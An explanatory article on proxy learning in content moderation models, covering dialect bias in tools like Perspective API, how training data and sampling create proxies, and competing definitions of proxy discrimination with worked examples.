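# Proxy learning in content moderation models

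## What proxy learning is and how moderation models decide

Social media companies and news sites use machine-learning models to help decide which posts to remove, hide or send to a human moderator. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which decisions should not rest, such as race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. A proxy is a signal available to the model that correlates with a protected attribute and can stand in for it, such as a dialect, a piece of slang or a language. Proxy learning occurs when a model learns in training to rely on a proxy and therefore treats posts by one group more harshly, without being told who belongs to the group.

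A well-known example comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which published the toxicity scores that Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave four short phrases. "Wussup, n\*gga!" scored 90%, while "What's up, bro!" scored 7%. "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, while "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%. The two high-scoring phrases are in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans and some other people speak. AAE speakers understand both phrases as harmless. The first contains a reclaimed slur, which members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud sense, and the second uses "his ass" to mean "him".

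Perspective's only input was text, and the crowd workers who labelled its training data had no information about authors either, so the gap must come from the words. The model may have been reacting to swearing rather than race, since the high-scoring versions contain a slur and the word "ass" and the others do not. Four scores are not enough to settle this, but they show how a rule against rudeness, applied to text alone, can penalise ordinary speech in one dialect and spare the same message in another.

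The 2019 scores came from the model Perspective used at the time, a convolutional neural network, which detects patterns in short stretches of text. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes its replacement, a single multilingual model that processes text character by character, so the 2019 scores don't describe the later service.

### From labelled posts to removal

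Platforms have used machine-learning classifiers for moderation since around 2016, according to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025). Their use grew quickly in 2020, when the pandemic reduced the number of human moderators while social media use rose. York and McSherry (2026) write in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that their organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued at the time that the change should be temporary, but it has lasted.

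A moderation classifier is a model that scores posts for breaking a rule, and a high enough score leads to removal or review. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), an early paper from Jigsaw, describes a classifier built from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to be likely to make someone leave the discussion. The team trained a network to predict these marks by adjusting its internal weights until comments marked toxic tended to score high and the rest tended to score low. This kind of training can reinforce any pattern that helps predict the marks, whether or not the pattern has much to do with rudeness.

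OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never receives the written policy. It has to infer the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the others. If the raters applied the policy unevenly, the classifier has no separate copy of it that anyone could use to correct the classifier.

The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is easy to misread. A Perspective score of 0.9 did not mean that nine in ten readers would object, or that the comment was very severe. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic. Toxic comments are less common in real discussions. In Dixon and colleagues' test set, raters had marked 9.6% of comments as toxic.

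Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which a post triggers some action. In the Coral Project's commenting software for publishers, which used Perspective, the default was 0.8. According to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a commenter whose text scored above the threshold got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scored too high, the software withheld it and sent it to a moderator. With the 2019 scores, both AAE phrases would have triggered the warning at that setting, while both equivalents would have been published without one.

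Large platforms separate scoring a post from acting on it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. Reviewers mark which policy a post violates, and Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes those marks as data for improving the models. A mistake that reviewers make consistently can therefore end up in the training data.

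The same skewed score can hurt different people depending on what a site does with it. Dixon and colleagues consider a model that scores comments too high when they contain the word "gay". If a site deletes every comment above a threshold, the skew harms people who want to use the word. If moderators instead review all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner while everyone else waits longer. If moderators publish in batches, the skew may not harm commenters at all. Dixon and colleagues therefore distinguish "unintended bias", a property of the model, from "unfairness", a property of how people use it.

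### Models that read the rule

Language models that are given a written policy are now replacing classifiers trained on labelled posts. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an openly available model of this type, in October 2025. It takes a policy and the content to judge, and returns a decision with its reasoning. To change a rule, a moderator can edit the policy instead of collecting thousands of new examples.

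Having the model work from the rule instead of raters' habits removes one source of the problem but leaves others. OpenAI trained the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments, so human labels still shape what counts as a correct reading of the policy. The underlying language models also learned from huge collections of text, and Hartmann and colleagues note that several developers had used Perspective to remove "toxic" material from such collections. If Perspective over-flagged AAE, the filtering removed more of it, and the models had less of the dialect to learn from.

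The older type of classifier is still in use. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the new model is slow and expensive to run on everything. In some domains, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that deserves attention and has the reasoning model examine only that, so the small classifiers still decide whose posts get examined.

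Meta has publicly moved furthest towards moderating with large language models. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the company had begun testing enforcement tools built on them. Meta (2026) said it would deploy more advanced systems over the next few years and depend less on outside contractors. Yet by June, language models had already replaced about half of the company's human review requests for the year, according to Financial Times sources relayed by 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reported a target of more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

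*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of the results. Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the new systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be right, because the systems could make fewer mistakes on average but more for speakers of one language or dialect. The 13% figure doesn't show how the remaining mistakes are distributed. Only a comparison by group could show that, which is why researchers have started to audit language-model moderators from outside.

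Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and the company offers users no direct help in moving to another one. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. After the shutdown nobody will be able to score new text with it, so Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets for researchers to analyse.

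### Counting the mistakes

A classifier can make a mistake by flagging an acceptable post or by missing one that breaks the rule. In an invented example, 20 of 100 posts break the rule.

| | Flagged | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the classifier flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of rule-breaking posts that it misses, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flagged posts that were acceptable, here 8 out of 24, or a third. A platform can therefore truthfully report a false positive rate of 10% even though a third of its removals are wrong.

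Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a higher threshold, the classifier might flag only 3 of the acceptable posts but catch only 11 of the 20 violations. The false positive rate would then fall below 4%, while the false negative rate would rise to 45%. Dixon and colleagues chose the threshold where the two rates were equal. This is a convenient convention for research, but a platform worried about terrorism and a newspaper worried about silencing its readers would each have reason to choose a different one.

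Calculating either rate requires knowing which posts are acceptable, which in practice means relying on human labels. If raters marked a harmless AAE tweet as offensive, a classifier that flags it is counted as correct, and the measured false positive rate for AAE is lower than the true rate.

To compare the rates between groups, researchers also need to know each author's group, but social media accounts rarely record race. Many studies therefore use a group estimator, a tool for guessing an author's group from other evidence. Sap and colleagues used one from earlier work by Su Lin Blodgett and others, who combined 60 million tweets carrying location data with US census figures on race and ethnicity. The estimator uses the words in a tweet to calculate the probability that it is in AAE and the probability that it is in white-aligned English, the researchers' label for English statistically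 associated with areas where mostly white Americans live.

The estimator is much better evidence about dialect than about race. When Sap and colleagues checked it against Twitter users who had stated their race in a survey, the correlation between the AAE probability and being African American was only 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This is partly because many African Americans write AAE only in some settings or never. A gap in false positive rates between AAE and white-aligned tweets therefore shows that a classifier handles two ways of writing differently, but does not by itself show that it treats Black and white authors differently. The estimator also plays no part in moderation, since researchers use it only to sort posts that have already been scored.

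### Topic, style and account

A post can mention a minority group, be written in a style typical of one, or come with data about the account behind it. Much of the confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish these cases when an error involves a minority group.

Researchers studied identity mentions early on. Dixon and colleagues reported that the first versions of Jigsaw's model gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced this to the training comments, where "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. The team concentrated on such words partly because the text of a comment is always available, while information about who wrote it usually isn't. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) likewise measures how much identity-related content in the text skews a classifier's scores.

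This kind of error depends on a comment's topic. "I am a gay man" describes its author, but the model had learned to associate the word "gay" with toxicity, and a straight reader commenting on a marriage law could use the same word. Gay people may well suffer more from the error if they write about being gay more often than others do. Showing this would require information about who wrote the comments, which a test built on identity words doesn't provide.

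The style of a phrase like "I saw his ass yesterday" is evidence about who is likely to have written it, even though the phrase names no group. Sap and colleagues presented their study as a departure on this point from earlier work on bias in hate speech datasets, which had looked only for explicit identity terms such as "woman" or "queer". A developer could therefore adjust a classifier to give "I am a gay man" and "I am a straight man" identical scores without changing the 95% score for the AAE phrase.

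Account and network data also describe the author, but need not appear in the text. They include where someone logs in, what their profile contains, how often they post and whom they follow. Perspective had none of these data, but platforms have them and use some in their enforcement systems. Meta describes a system that recognised an account takeover from a login in a new location followed by a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that the company uses profile details and posting patterns to detect impersonators. Both examples concern fraud and are not evidence that any hate speech model uses the same data. But a person's location and contacts can reveal ethnicity or religion more reliably than one sentence does, so a model that received them would have stronger proxies available.

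There is nonetheless a serious case for giving moderation models more information about authors. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to accept as input who is speaking, who the target is and what came before, because without that context a reclaimed slur looks the same as an attack. They acknowledge that this would mean storing more personal data about the people least able to bear the risk. The information a model needs to recognise a friendly greeting between two Black users would also identify them as Black more directly than their dialect does.

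## How training turns a correlation into a reason for removal

A moderation classifier learns to predict what raters marked, which can differ from what the rule forbids. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's label. If 100 posts look identical to the model and raters marked 12 of them as violations, the average penalty is lowest when the model scores each post at 0.12. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) includes a proof that, in general, the true probability of the label given the input, here P(label | text), minimises the expected penalty, provided the model can represent it. In practice, training searches a restricted family of functions, and *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) notes that even the best function in such a family may give scores that don't match the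 true frequencies.

If raters make more mistakes on one kind of writing, those mistakes are part of P(label | text), and the model lowers its penalty by using any signal that helps predict them.

### A worked example

On a hypothetical platform, group A writes 10% of the posts and group B writes the rest. In each group, 5% of posts break the rule. Raters catch every violation, but they also wrongly mark 20% of A's acceptable posts and 2% of B's as violations. The model's input doesn't include the author's group, but it does include a dialect marker, such as a spelling or verb form, that appears in 60% of A's posts and 5% of B's. Within each group, the marker is unrelated to whether a post breaks the rule and to whether raters misjudge it.

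Out of 100,000 acceptable posts, A wrote 10,000 and B wrote 90,000.

| | By A | By B | Wrongly marked | Share wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 6,000 | 4,500 | 1,200 + 90 = 1,290 | 12.3% |
| Without the marker | 4,000 | 85,500 | 800 + 1,710 = 2,510 | 2.8% |

The odds of a "violation" label on an acceptable post are 1,290 to 9,210 (0.140) with the marker. Without it, they are 2,510 to 86,990 (0.029), so the marker multiplies the odds by about 4.9. If the group were known for certain, the odds would be 20 to 80 for A and 2 to 98 for B, a factor of about 12.

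The marker's factor is smaller because group B wrote 43% of the acceptable posts that contain the marker. Those posts also get the higher score, although raters rarely misjudge group B, while group A's 4,000 acceptable posts without the marker get the lower score. The model penalizes a way of writing, so it penalizes group A only to the extent that A writes that way.

The raters in this example are right about 96% of all posts, but they wrongly mark a larger share of acceptable posts in one group than in the other. If the shares had been equal, however large, the marker would have predicted nothing and its factor would have been 1.

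### From a higher score to a removal

Logistic regression, one of the simplest text classifiers, adds up a weight for each feature of a text and converts the total into a probability. Adding a weight to the total multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Suppose such a model learns the factor of 4.9 for the marker, and a site acts on scores above 0.8, the default in Coral Project's software. The marker raises the score of a plain greeting from 0.03 to 0.13, and the greeting stays up. It raises the score of a heated but acceptable comment from 0.5 to 0.83, which is above the threshold. Any post that would otherwise have scored between about 0.45 and 0.8 crosses the threshold because of the marker. If the marker identified the group with certainty, that range would start at about 0.25.

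A modest shift in score therefore does harm mainly among borderline posts, such as arguments, jokes and posts with swearing. The amount of harm depends on which posts the raters mislabel. If their mistakes fall at random among acceptable posts, as in the example, a model that estimated P(label | text) exactly would raise the score of a post with an even chance of breaking the rule only from 51% to 56%. A jump to 83% requires either that the raters' mistakes cluster on borderline posts or that the model is too simple to treat those posts separately. Clustering seems likely, since few raters would mistake a remark about the weather for abuse in any dialect.

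Raters' mistakes are one route to proxy learning. Several others can produce it even if every label is right.

### Collecting posts by keyword

Abusive posts are rare, so researchers often search for them with lists of slurs and insults. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), which describes a hate speech detection contest, notes that focused searches give more biased datasets, but that a fully random sample contains very few hateful posts and takes far more labelling.

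The search alone can create a correlation, as another example with invented numbers shows. A team labels 10,000 random posts. Group A wrote 10% of them and group B wrote the rest, and 5% of each group's posts break the rule. The team then adds 5,000 posts found by keyword. The keywords are common in A's casual speech, so A wrote half of these posts, and 40% of each group's posts break the rule. In the combined dataset, 30% of A's posts are violations, compared with 13% of B's.

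A model with enough data could attribute the excess to the keywords rather than the dialect, because selecting posts by their text doesn't change P(label | text). With less data, the model also attributes it to whatever appears alongside the keywords. *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, a 2022 paper, reports that the hateful tweets still available in one collection were largely attacks on women, and that classifiers trained on it produced false positives on women-related terms elsewhere.

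Two datasets of labelled tweets recur throughout this field, and they were sampled differently. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) classes the Davidson dataset, about 25,000 tweets from 2017, as a keyword sample, with the most slurs and profanity of the three datasets it compares. The Founta dataset, about 100,000 tweets from 2018, combines a random sample with extra tweets that were likely to be abusive, and has many more clean posts. Both still contain a far higher share of abuse than ordinary social media.

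*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes similar problems with OpenAI's moderation classifier. The model gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets from academic datasets. It could also mistake the bare phrase "all immigrants" for hate. Of the 21 training examples containing that phrase, 17 were hateful.

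### Missing context about speaker and audience

Sometimes the text of a post doesn't show whether it is an attack. Suppose 100 identical posts contain a reclaimed slur. Members of the group wrote 70 of them as friendly greetings, and outsiders wrote the other 30 as attacks. If raters know who wrote each post and label all 100 correctly, a model that sees only the text does best by scoring every post 0.3, although each post's correct score is 0 or 1. If raters see only the text and assume it is an attack, they mark all 100 posts as attacks and the model learns a score near 1.

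Dialect helps the model predict labels here, and its effect is not always harmful. If the labels are correct, features of AAE around a slur would suggest friendly in-group use and should lower the score. The model never learns this exception if its labels come from raters who lack that context. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) note in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that crowd workers labelled both the Davidson and the Founta datasets, and that a lack of social context makes biased labels more likely.

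Even attentive raters often disagree about how to judge a text. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of comments, including over whether they would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform.

### Real differences in base rates

Groups may also differ in how often they break a rule as written, for instance because a ban on profanity covers words that one group uses more. If every label on the invented platform is now correct, and 10% of A's posts break the rule compared with 5% of B's, the marker multiplies the odds of a violation by about 1.5. A model that can't tell from the rest of the text whether a post breaks the rule will lower its penalty and become more accurate by using the marker.

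Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, stresses that discrimination law forbids much reasoning of this kind even when it is statistically sound. Race and sex help predict outcomes that banks and employers care about, but the law restricts their use anyway. Similarly, the marker's accuracy doesn't justify removing an acceptable post by a member of A because of what other members have written.

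A platform would struggle to show that such a difference exists, because it would have to count violations using labels. If raters mark too many of A's posts, the labels will contain a difference even when there is none in the groups' behavior. In the first worked example, raters marked 24% of A's posts and 6.9% of B's, although both groups broke the rule equally often.

### When the text settles the answer

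All the routes so far depend on wrong labels, incomplete text or too little data to separate the marker from the features that appear with it. If every label is correct and the text fully determines whether a post breaks the rule, then P(label | text) is 0 or 1 for every post. The rest of the text already determines the label, so the marker adds no information. Its factor is 1, and the ideal predictor ignores it even if it correlates strongly with violations across the dataset. Any dependence on the marker that remains in a trained model must come from finite data or from the learning method.

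Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, tested this limiting case and found that ordinary training still fails. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input numbers each. One number matched the label perfectly. Another, the shortcut, matched it 90% of the time but was ten times larger. The other 298 were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, on test data where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label 90% of the time.

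The model had used the shortcut for the 90% of training examples where it worked, and memorised the noise in the remaining 10%. Puli and colleagues trace this to a known tendency of cross-entropy training. When some combination of inputs separates the classes perfectly, training moves towards the solution that separates them by a fixed margin with the smallest weights. A large-valued shortcut needs only a small weight, so a solution that combines the shortcut with memorised noise can have smaller weights overall than one that uses the perfect signal. The model was still doing no better than chance after 50,000 passes through the data.

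### Too few examples from one group

Group A wrote a tenth of the posts on the invented platform, so its posts contribute about a tenth of the training penalty, and its less common expressions may appear only a few times. Suppose a harmless expression occurs in five training posts, each with the usual 5% chance of breaking the rule for some other reason. There is a 23% chance that at least one of them does, which would give the expression a violation rate of at least 20% in the training data. A harmless expression that occurs in 500 posts is very unlikely to reach that rate by chance.

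Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) found in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* that, with too little data, gradient descent overestimates the importance of many weakly predictive features. Gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps. Dialect markers are weakly predictive features, since each is only weak evidence of whether a post breaks a rule.

Collecting equal numbers of examples from each group may not be enough for a model to treat the groups equally. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares one model trained on two groups together with two models trained on each group separately. It divides the gap in error between the groups under the shared model by the gap under the separate models, and counts a ratio above 1 as amplification. Subramonian and colleagues show mathematically that amplification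 can occur even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading correlation. The amount depends on the numbers of features, parameters and examples, and on when training stops. The theory covers a simplified linear model, and they acknowledge that some mechanisms may differ in nonlinear networks.

Training data in languages other than English can be very scarce. Only about 5% of the training samples for OpenAI's 2022 classifier were non-English, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously evaluated its performance on those languages.

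### A preference for signals that are easy to learn

Recognising a spelling is easier than recognising sarcasm. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on an easy signal that happens to correlate with the label instead of on the property that defines the label.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how well a signal predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it. In their artificial data, a core signal was right 90% of the time, and a shortcut was right less often but could be enlarged to stand out. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times larger, neural networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones.

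Linear models showed little of this bias, which seems to conflict with Puli and colleagues' result. The data probably explain the difference. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained only the two signals, while Puli and colleagues' included hundreds of columns of noise that a model could use to memorise the exceptions. Real text also contains plenty of detail that a model could use this way.

Easy signals can also make a model more skewed than its labels. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, measure this by taking, for each group and each label, the rate at which the model predicts the label minus the rate at which it occurs in the data:

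Δ = P(predicted label | group) − P(actual label | group)

They count Δ as positive amplification when it widens the existing difference, and average over groups and labels. Raters on the invented platform marked 24% of A's posts, so a model that flagged 30% of them would add bias of its own. A threshold can add bias even when the scores have no errors. Suppose the only information the model has about some posts is that 60% of such posts are violations. It correctly scores each at 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 then flags all of them.

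Hall and colleagues tested image classifiers, using colour inversion to create two artificial groups. They inverted more than half of the pictures in one class and fewer than half in the other. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the network could detect the inversion but could not yet recognise the objects. When they made inversion the label and the object the group, early training dampened the bias instead. They also blended a "group" picture with a "class" picture, and amplification appeared once the group picture became the more visible of the two. If the same holds for text, the risk of amplification is greatest when dialect is much easier to detect than offence.

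Evidence from text classifiers supports part of this account. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in Civil Comments, a large set of news-site comments labeled for toxicity. They kept ten that reliably correlated with a label, six of which contained identity terms. They then edited the patterns out of comments while trying to preserve the meaning. Removing each of the ten lowered the scores of two trained classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, although the editor often removed several patterns at once, which inflates the effect of each. RoBERTa had the stronger general language training but was less accurate than BERT on its worst combination of identity and label (56% against 59%).

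These patterns concern topics more than authors' styles. Patterns in training data also don't necessarily show how a model will behave. In a different task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, Ravuru and Srivastava found a pattern that multiplied the odds of a label by 10, but neither model relied on it.

One of the ten patterns in Civil Comments was how often a comment says "you". Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that language models labeling the same collection also give that word too much weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. The models' instructions included a definition of toxicity, so a written rule does not prevent a model from relying on a surface feature. The word "you" does not indicate ethnicity or religion, but a model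 could rely on a dialect feature in the same way.

### Feedback from removals and reports

A platform's past moderation decisions are a convenient source of training labels. The Coral Project described Perspective as using "existing databases of accepted/rejected comments". If moderators habitually rejected comments in one dialect, a model trained on their decisions will learn to do the same, and its own removals can become training examples for the next model.

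User reports can start this cycle even if reviewers are impartial. Suppose users report 6% of A's acceptable posts and 2% of B's, and reviewers wrongly uphold 10% of these reports for both groups. If the platform treats unreported posts as acceptable, it will wrongly record 0.6% of A's acceptable posts as violations, three times the 0.2% for B.

The current model may also influence which posts people label next. OpenAI's team scored a large random sample of its traffic, then sent labellers a mix of randomly chosen texts, texts with high scores, and texts with scores close to 0.5. About 40% of this selection was undesired content, compared with 3.4% of a random one. The method finds rare abuse efficiently, and careful labellers can correct the false positives it selects, but labellers who make the same mistake as the model will confirm the error.

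Newer systems have the same loop in a different form. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that compares each new post with a library of past cases and adds to that library from its own logs. Human moderators audit samples of the logged cases. To build the initial library, 20 senior moderators labelled cases, and the team accepted a batch only if agreement exceeded 95% in a blind review of a random tenth. The raters in the worked example would pass this test against a flawless reviewer because they are right 96% of the time, even though they misjudge a fifth of A's acceptable posts. Markov and colleagues saw this weakness in agreement rates, so they instead audited texts that labellers had marked as undesired or that the model scored above 50%.

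*CoPE* (2025), which presents a small moderation model that works from a written policy, recommends training on users' appeals as well as moderators' decisions. Appeals can expose wrongful removals, but only when users file them. Language models can also supply labels. GPT-4 helped label training data for OpenAI's moderation classifiers, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). If a labelling model has a surface bias like the one Yue and Vance measured, a smaller classifier trained on its labels could learn that bias.

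### Why hiding the attribute does not help

The model in the worked example never had access to the protected attribute. Withholding the attribute is a remedy known as blindness. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, notes that few researchers favour it because machine learning can effectively recreate the attribute from the other inputs, sometimes by combining features that each look innocent.

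Before reading a post on the invented platform, the odds that A wrote it are 1 to 9. Suppose a number of ordinary expressions each appear twice as often in A's posts as in B's, independently of one another. One such expression raises the odds only to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. Five raise them to 32 to 9, or 78%, and seven raise them to 128 to 9, or 93%. An acceptable post containing seven has about 11 times the odds of a "violation" label as one known to come from B. If the post were known to come from A, the factor would be 12.

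Deleting the strongest marker leaves the others in place. Hellman describes the same difficulty in lending. If the law forbade a bank's model from using postcodes, the model would use other traits that correlate with race, perhaps slightly less well, and if the law forbade those, it would use still others. This happens without any intention, because the system relies on whatever predicts the outcome. The model can add up a small positive weight for each expression without first inferring the author's group, so a developer who inspects its inputs one at a time may find nothing that looks like race.

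## What counts as relying on a proxy

A developer who finds no input that looks like race still has to decide what would count as the model relying on a proxy. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and the same model can rely on a proxy under one definition but not under another.

Suppose the invented platform now runs a simple model. In each group, 5% of posts break the rule, and the model removes all of them. Another 20% are heated but acceptable, and the model removes these only if they contain the dialect marker. As before, group A writes 10% of the posts, and the marker appears in 60% of A's posts and 5% of B's, whatever the post is about.

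### Four definitions applied to one model

The simplest definition compares outcomes. The model removes 17% of A's posts (the 5% that break the rule, plus 60% of the heated 20%) and 6% of B's. It therefore violates demographic parity, which requires that

P(removed | A) = P(removed | B)

A related standard, equalised odds, makes the comparison separately for posts that break the rule and posts that don't. The model fails this too, because it removes 12.6% of A's acceptable posts and 1.1% of B's. An auditor can calculate these figures without seeing inside the model, but the figures don't show the cause. They would be the same if the model had acted on some other feature that was equally common in A's posts.

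A second definition concerns what the marker reveals. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, describe proxy capacity as the extent to which someone could recreate the protected attribute from the proxy. Here

P(A | marker) = (0.60 × 0.10) / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 57%

compared with 10% for a random post. This is a fact about the posts, and it would stay at 57% if the platform replaced its model with one that deleted only scam links. Weerts and colleagues give the example of photographs of faces. A model could probably predict skin colour from them, but this doesn't mean that every system trained on them uses skin colour. Likewise, a probe that recovers dialect from a model's internal representation demonstrates capacity and nothing more. Capacity also depends on the population. As Tschantz points out, a correlation can be strong in one city and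 absent in the surrounding state.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, add the missing half. In their definition, a model has proxy use if some component of it, meaning an intermediate step in its calculation, is both associated with the protected attribute and influential on the output. They measure the two properties as

association = 1 − [H(component | group) + H(group | component)] / H(component, group)

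influence = P(the decision changes when the component takes its value from another random post)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The association is 0 if the component and the group are independent and 1 if each perfectly predicts the other. The marker's association is 0.16. Its influence is 3.8%, because a swap changes the outcome only for heated posts (20%) and when the two posts differ in the marker (19%). Whether these values amount to proxy use depends on two thresholds that the analyst chooses.

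The fourth definition is causal. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, imagine setting the proxy by hand, written "do", and letting any consequences follow. A model is free of proxy discrimination if

P(removed | do(marker present)) = P(removed | do(marker absent))

The model would remove 25% of posts if they all contained the marker and 5% if none did. The intervention is on the proxy because an experimenter can edit a word but can't reassign a person's race. Weerts and colleagues expect that an auditor could show that a hiring model marks down CVs for containing the word "women's", but they consider it difficult to obtain meaningful alternatives for something as subtle as writing style.

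If writing in a dialect also changes which swearwords a person uses, the causal definition includes that change in the intervention on dialect, while Datta and colleagues' influence measure for proxy use leaves the rest of the post unchanged. Tschantz shows that a model can meet either definition without meeting the other. It can ignore an input but still respond to the input's downstream effects, or it can use an input in two ways that cancel out.

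### A model that balances its mistakes

Cancelling is a practical problem because it can hide the use of a proxy. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that lends by neighbourhood to favour white applicants and hides the pattern by also approving other people who have shown little interest in a loan. Approvals are then uncorrelated with race, but the bank still uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race.

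Suppose the platform's developers notice the gap between 17% and 6% and tune the model until the gap disappears. The new model removes heated posts with the marker in sports threads and heated posts without the marker in politics threads. Each group writes half its posts in sports threads and half in politics threads.

| | First model | Balanced model | Scam-link filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, group A / group B | 17% / 6% | 15% / 15% | 5% / 5% |
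| Posts with the marker that A wrote | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Influence of the marker | 3.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Removed if all posts had the marker / if none did | 25% / 5% | 15% / 15% | 5% / 5% |

The balanced model satisfies demographic parity, equalised odds and the causal criterion, yet the marker still determines the model's decision on every heated post. Of the four definitions, only proxy use distinguishes this model from the harmless scam-link filter. Kilbertus and colleagues also offer a stricter version of their criterion, which compares posts whose other features are the same. This version detects the problem when applied to sports threads alone.

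*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) makes the same objection to equal averages. If a police force lowered the risk scores of some members of a disadvantaged race until the group averages matched, it would still treat the remaining members unfairly.

Detecting proxy use requires access to the model's workings. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on how outputs depend on inputs can satisfy four modest conditions at once. One condition is that adding an input the model ignores should make no difference, and another is that replacing an input with a calculation that perfectly predicts it should not make proxy use disappear. Datta and colleagues therefore define proxy use by the steps in the program, so two models can make the same decision on every post even though only one counts as using a proxy. This definition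 can be applied to a decision tree, where the steps are explicit. A neural network has no such obvious list of steps, and Datta and colleagues left deep learning to future work.

### A test for revealing features

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a pass-or-fail test for capacity, designed for inputs such as those on a loan application. The test uses neither the model's decisions nor the labels, so it cannot detect whether the model uses a proxy. Sharma works for Upstart, an American online lending marketplace that funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods.

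The test flags a feature if, in any region of its values, the group's share of the records reaches a threshold:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population and B, which has nothing to do with group B, is the strength of evidence required. The evidence from a region is the ratio between how often its values occur inside the group and how often they occur outside it. For the dialect marker this is 60% / 5% = 12. With π = 0.10, the thresholds for the two values of B that Sharma uses as illustrations are

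T = 1.9 / 2.8 = 68% for B = 19

T = 0.3 / 1.2 = 25% for B = 3

Group A wrote 57% of the posts with the marker, so the test flags the marker at B = 3 and clears it at B = 19. B = 3 is a conventional minimum for evidence worth reporting, and B = 19 corresponds to 95% certainty about a group that makes up half the population. Neither value is based on a measure of harm. Sharma leaves the choice to the organisation and suggests taking reference points from features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores. This keeps decisions consistent, but it also repeats any mistakes those reviewers made.

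The formula solves a problem with fixed cutoffs. If the test required 95% certainty for every group, a feature would need evidence of 171 to count as a proxy for group A, and very few features of a minority's dialect would qualify.

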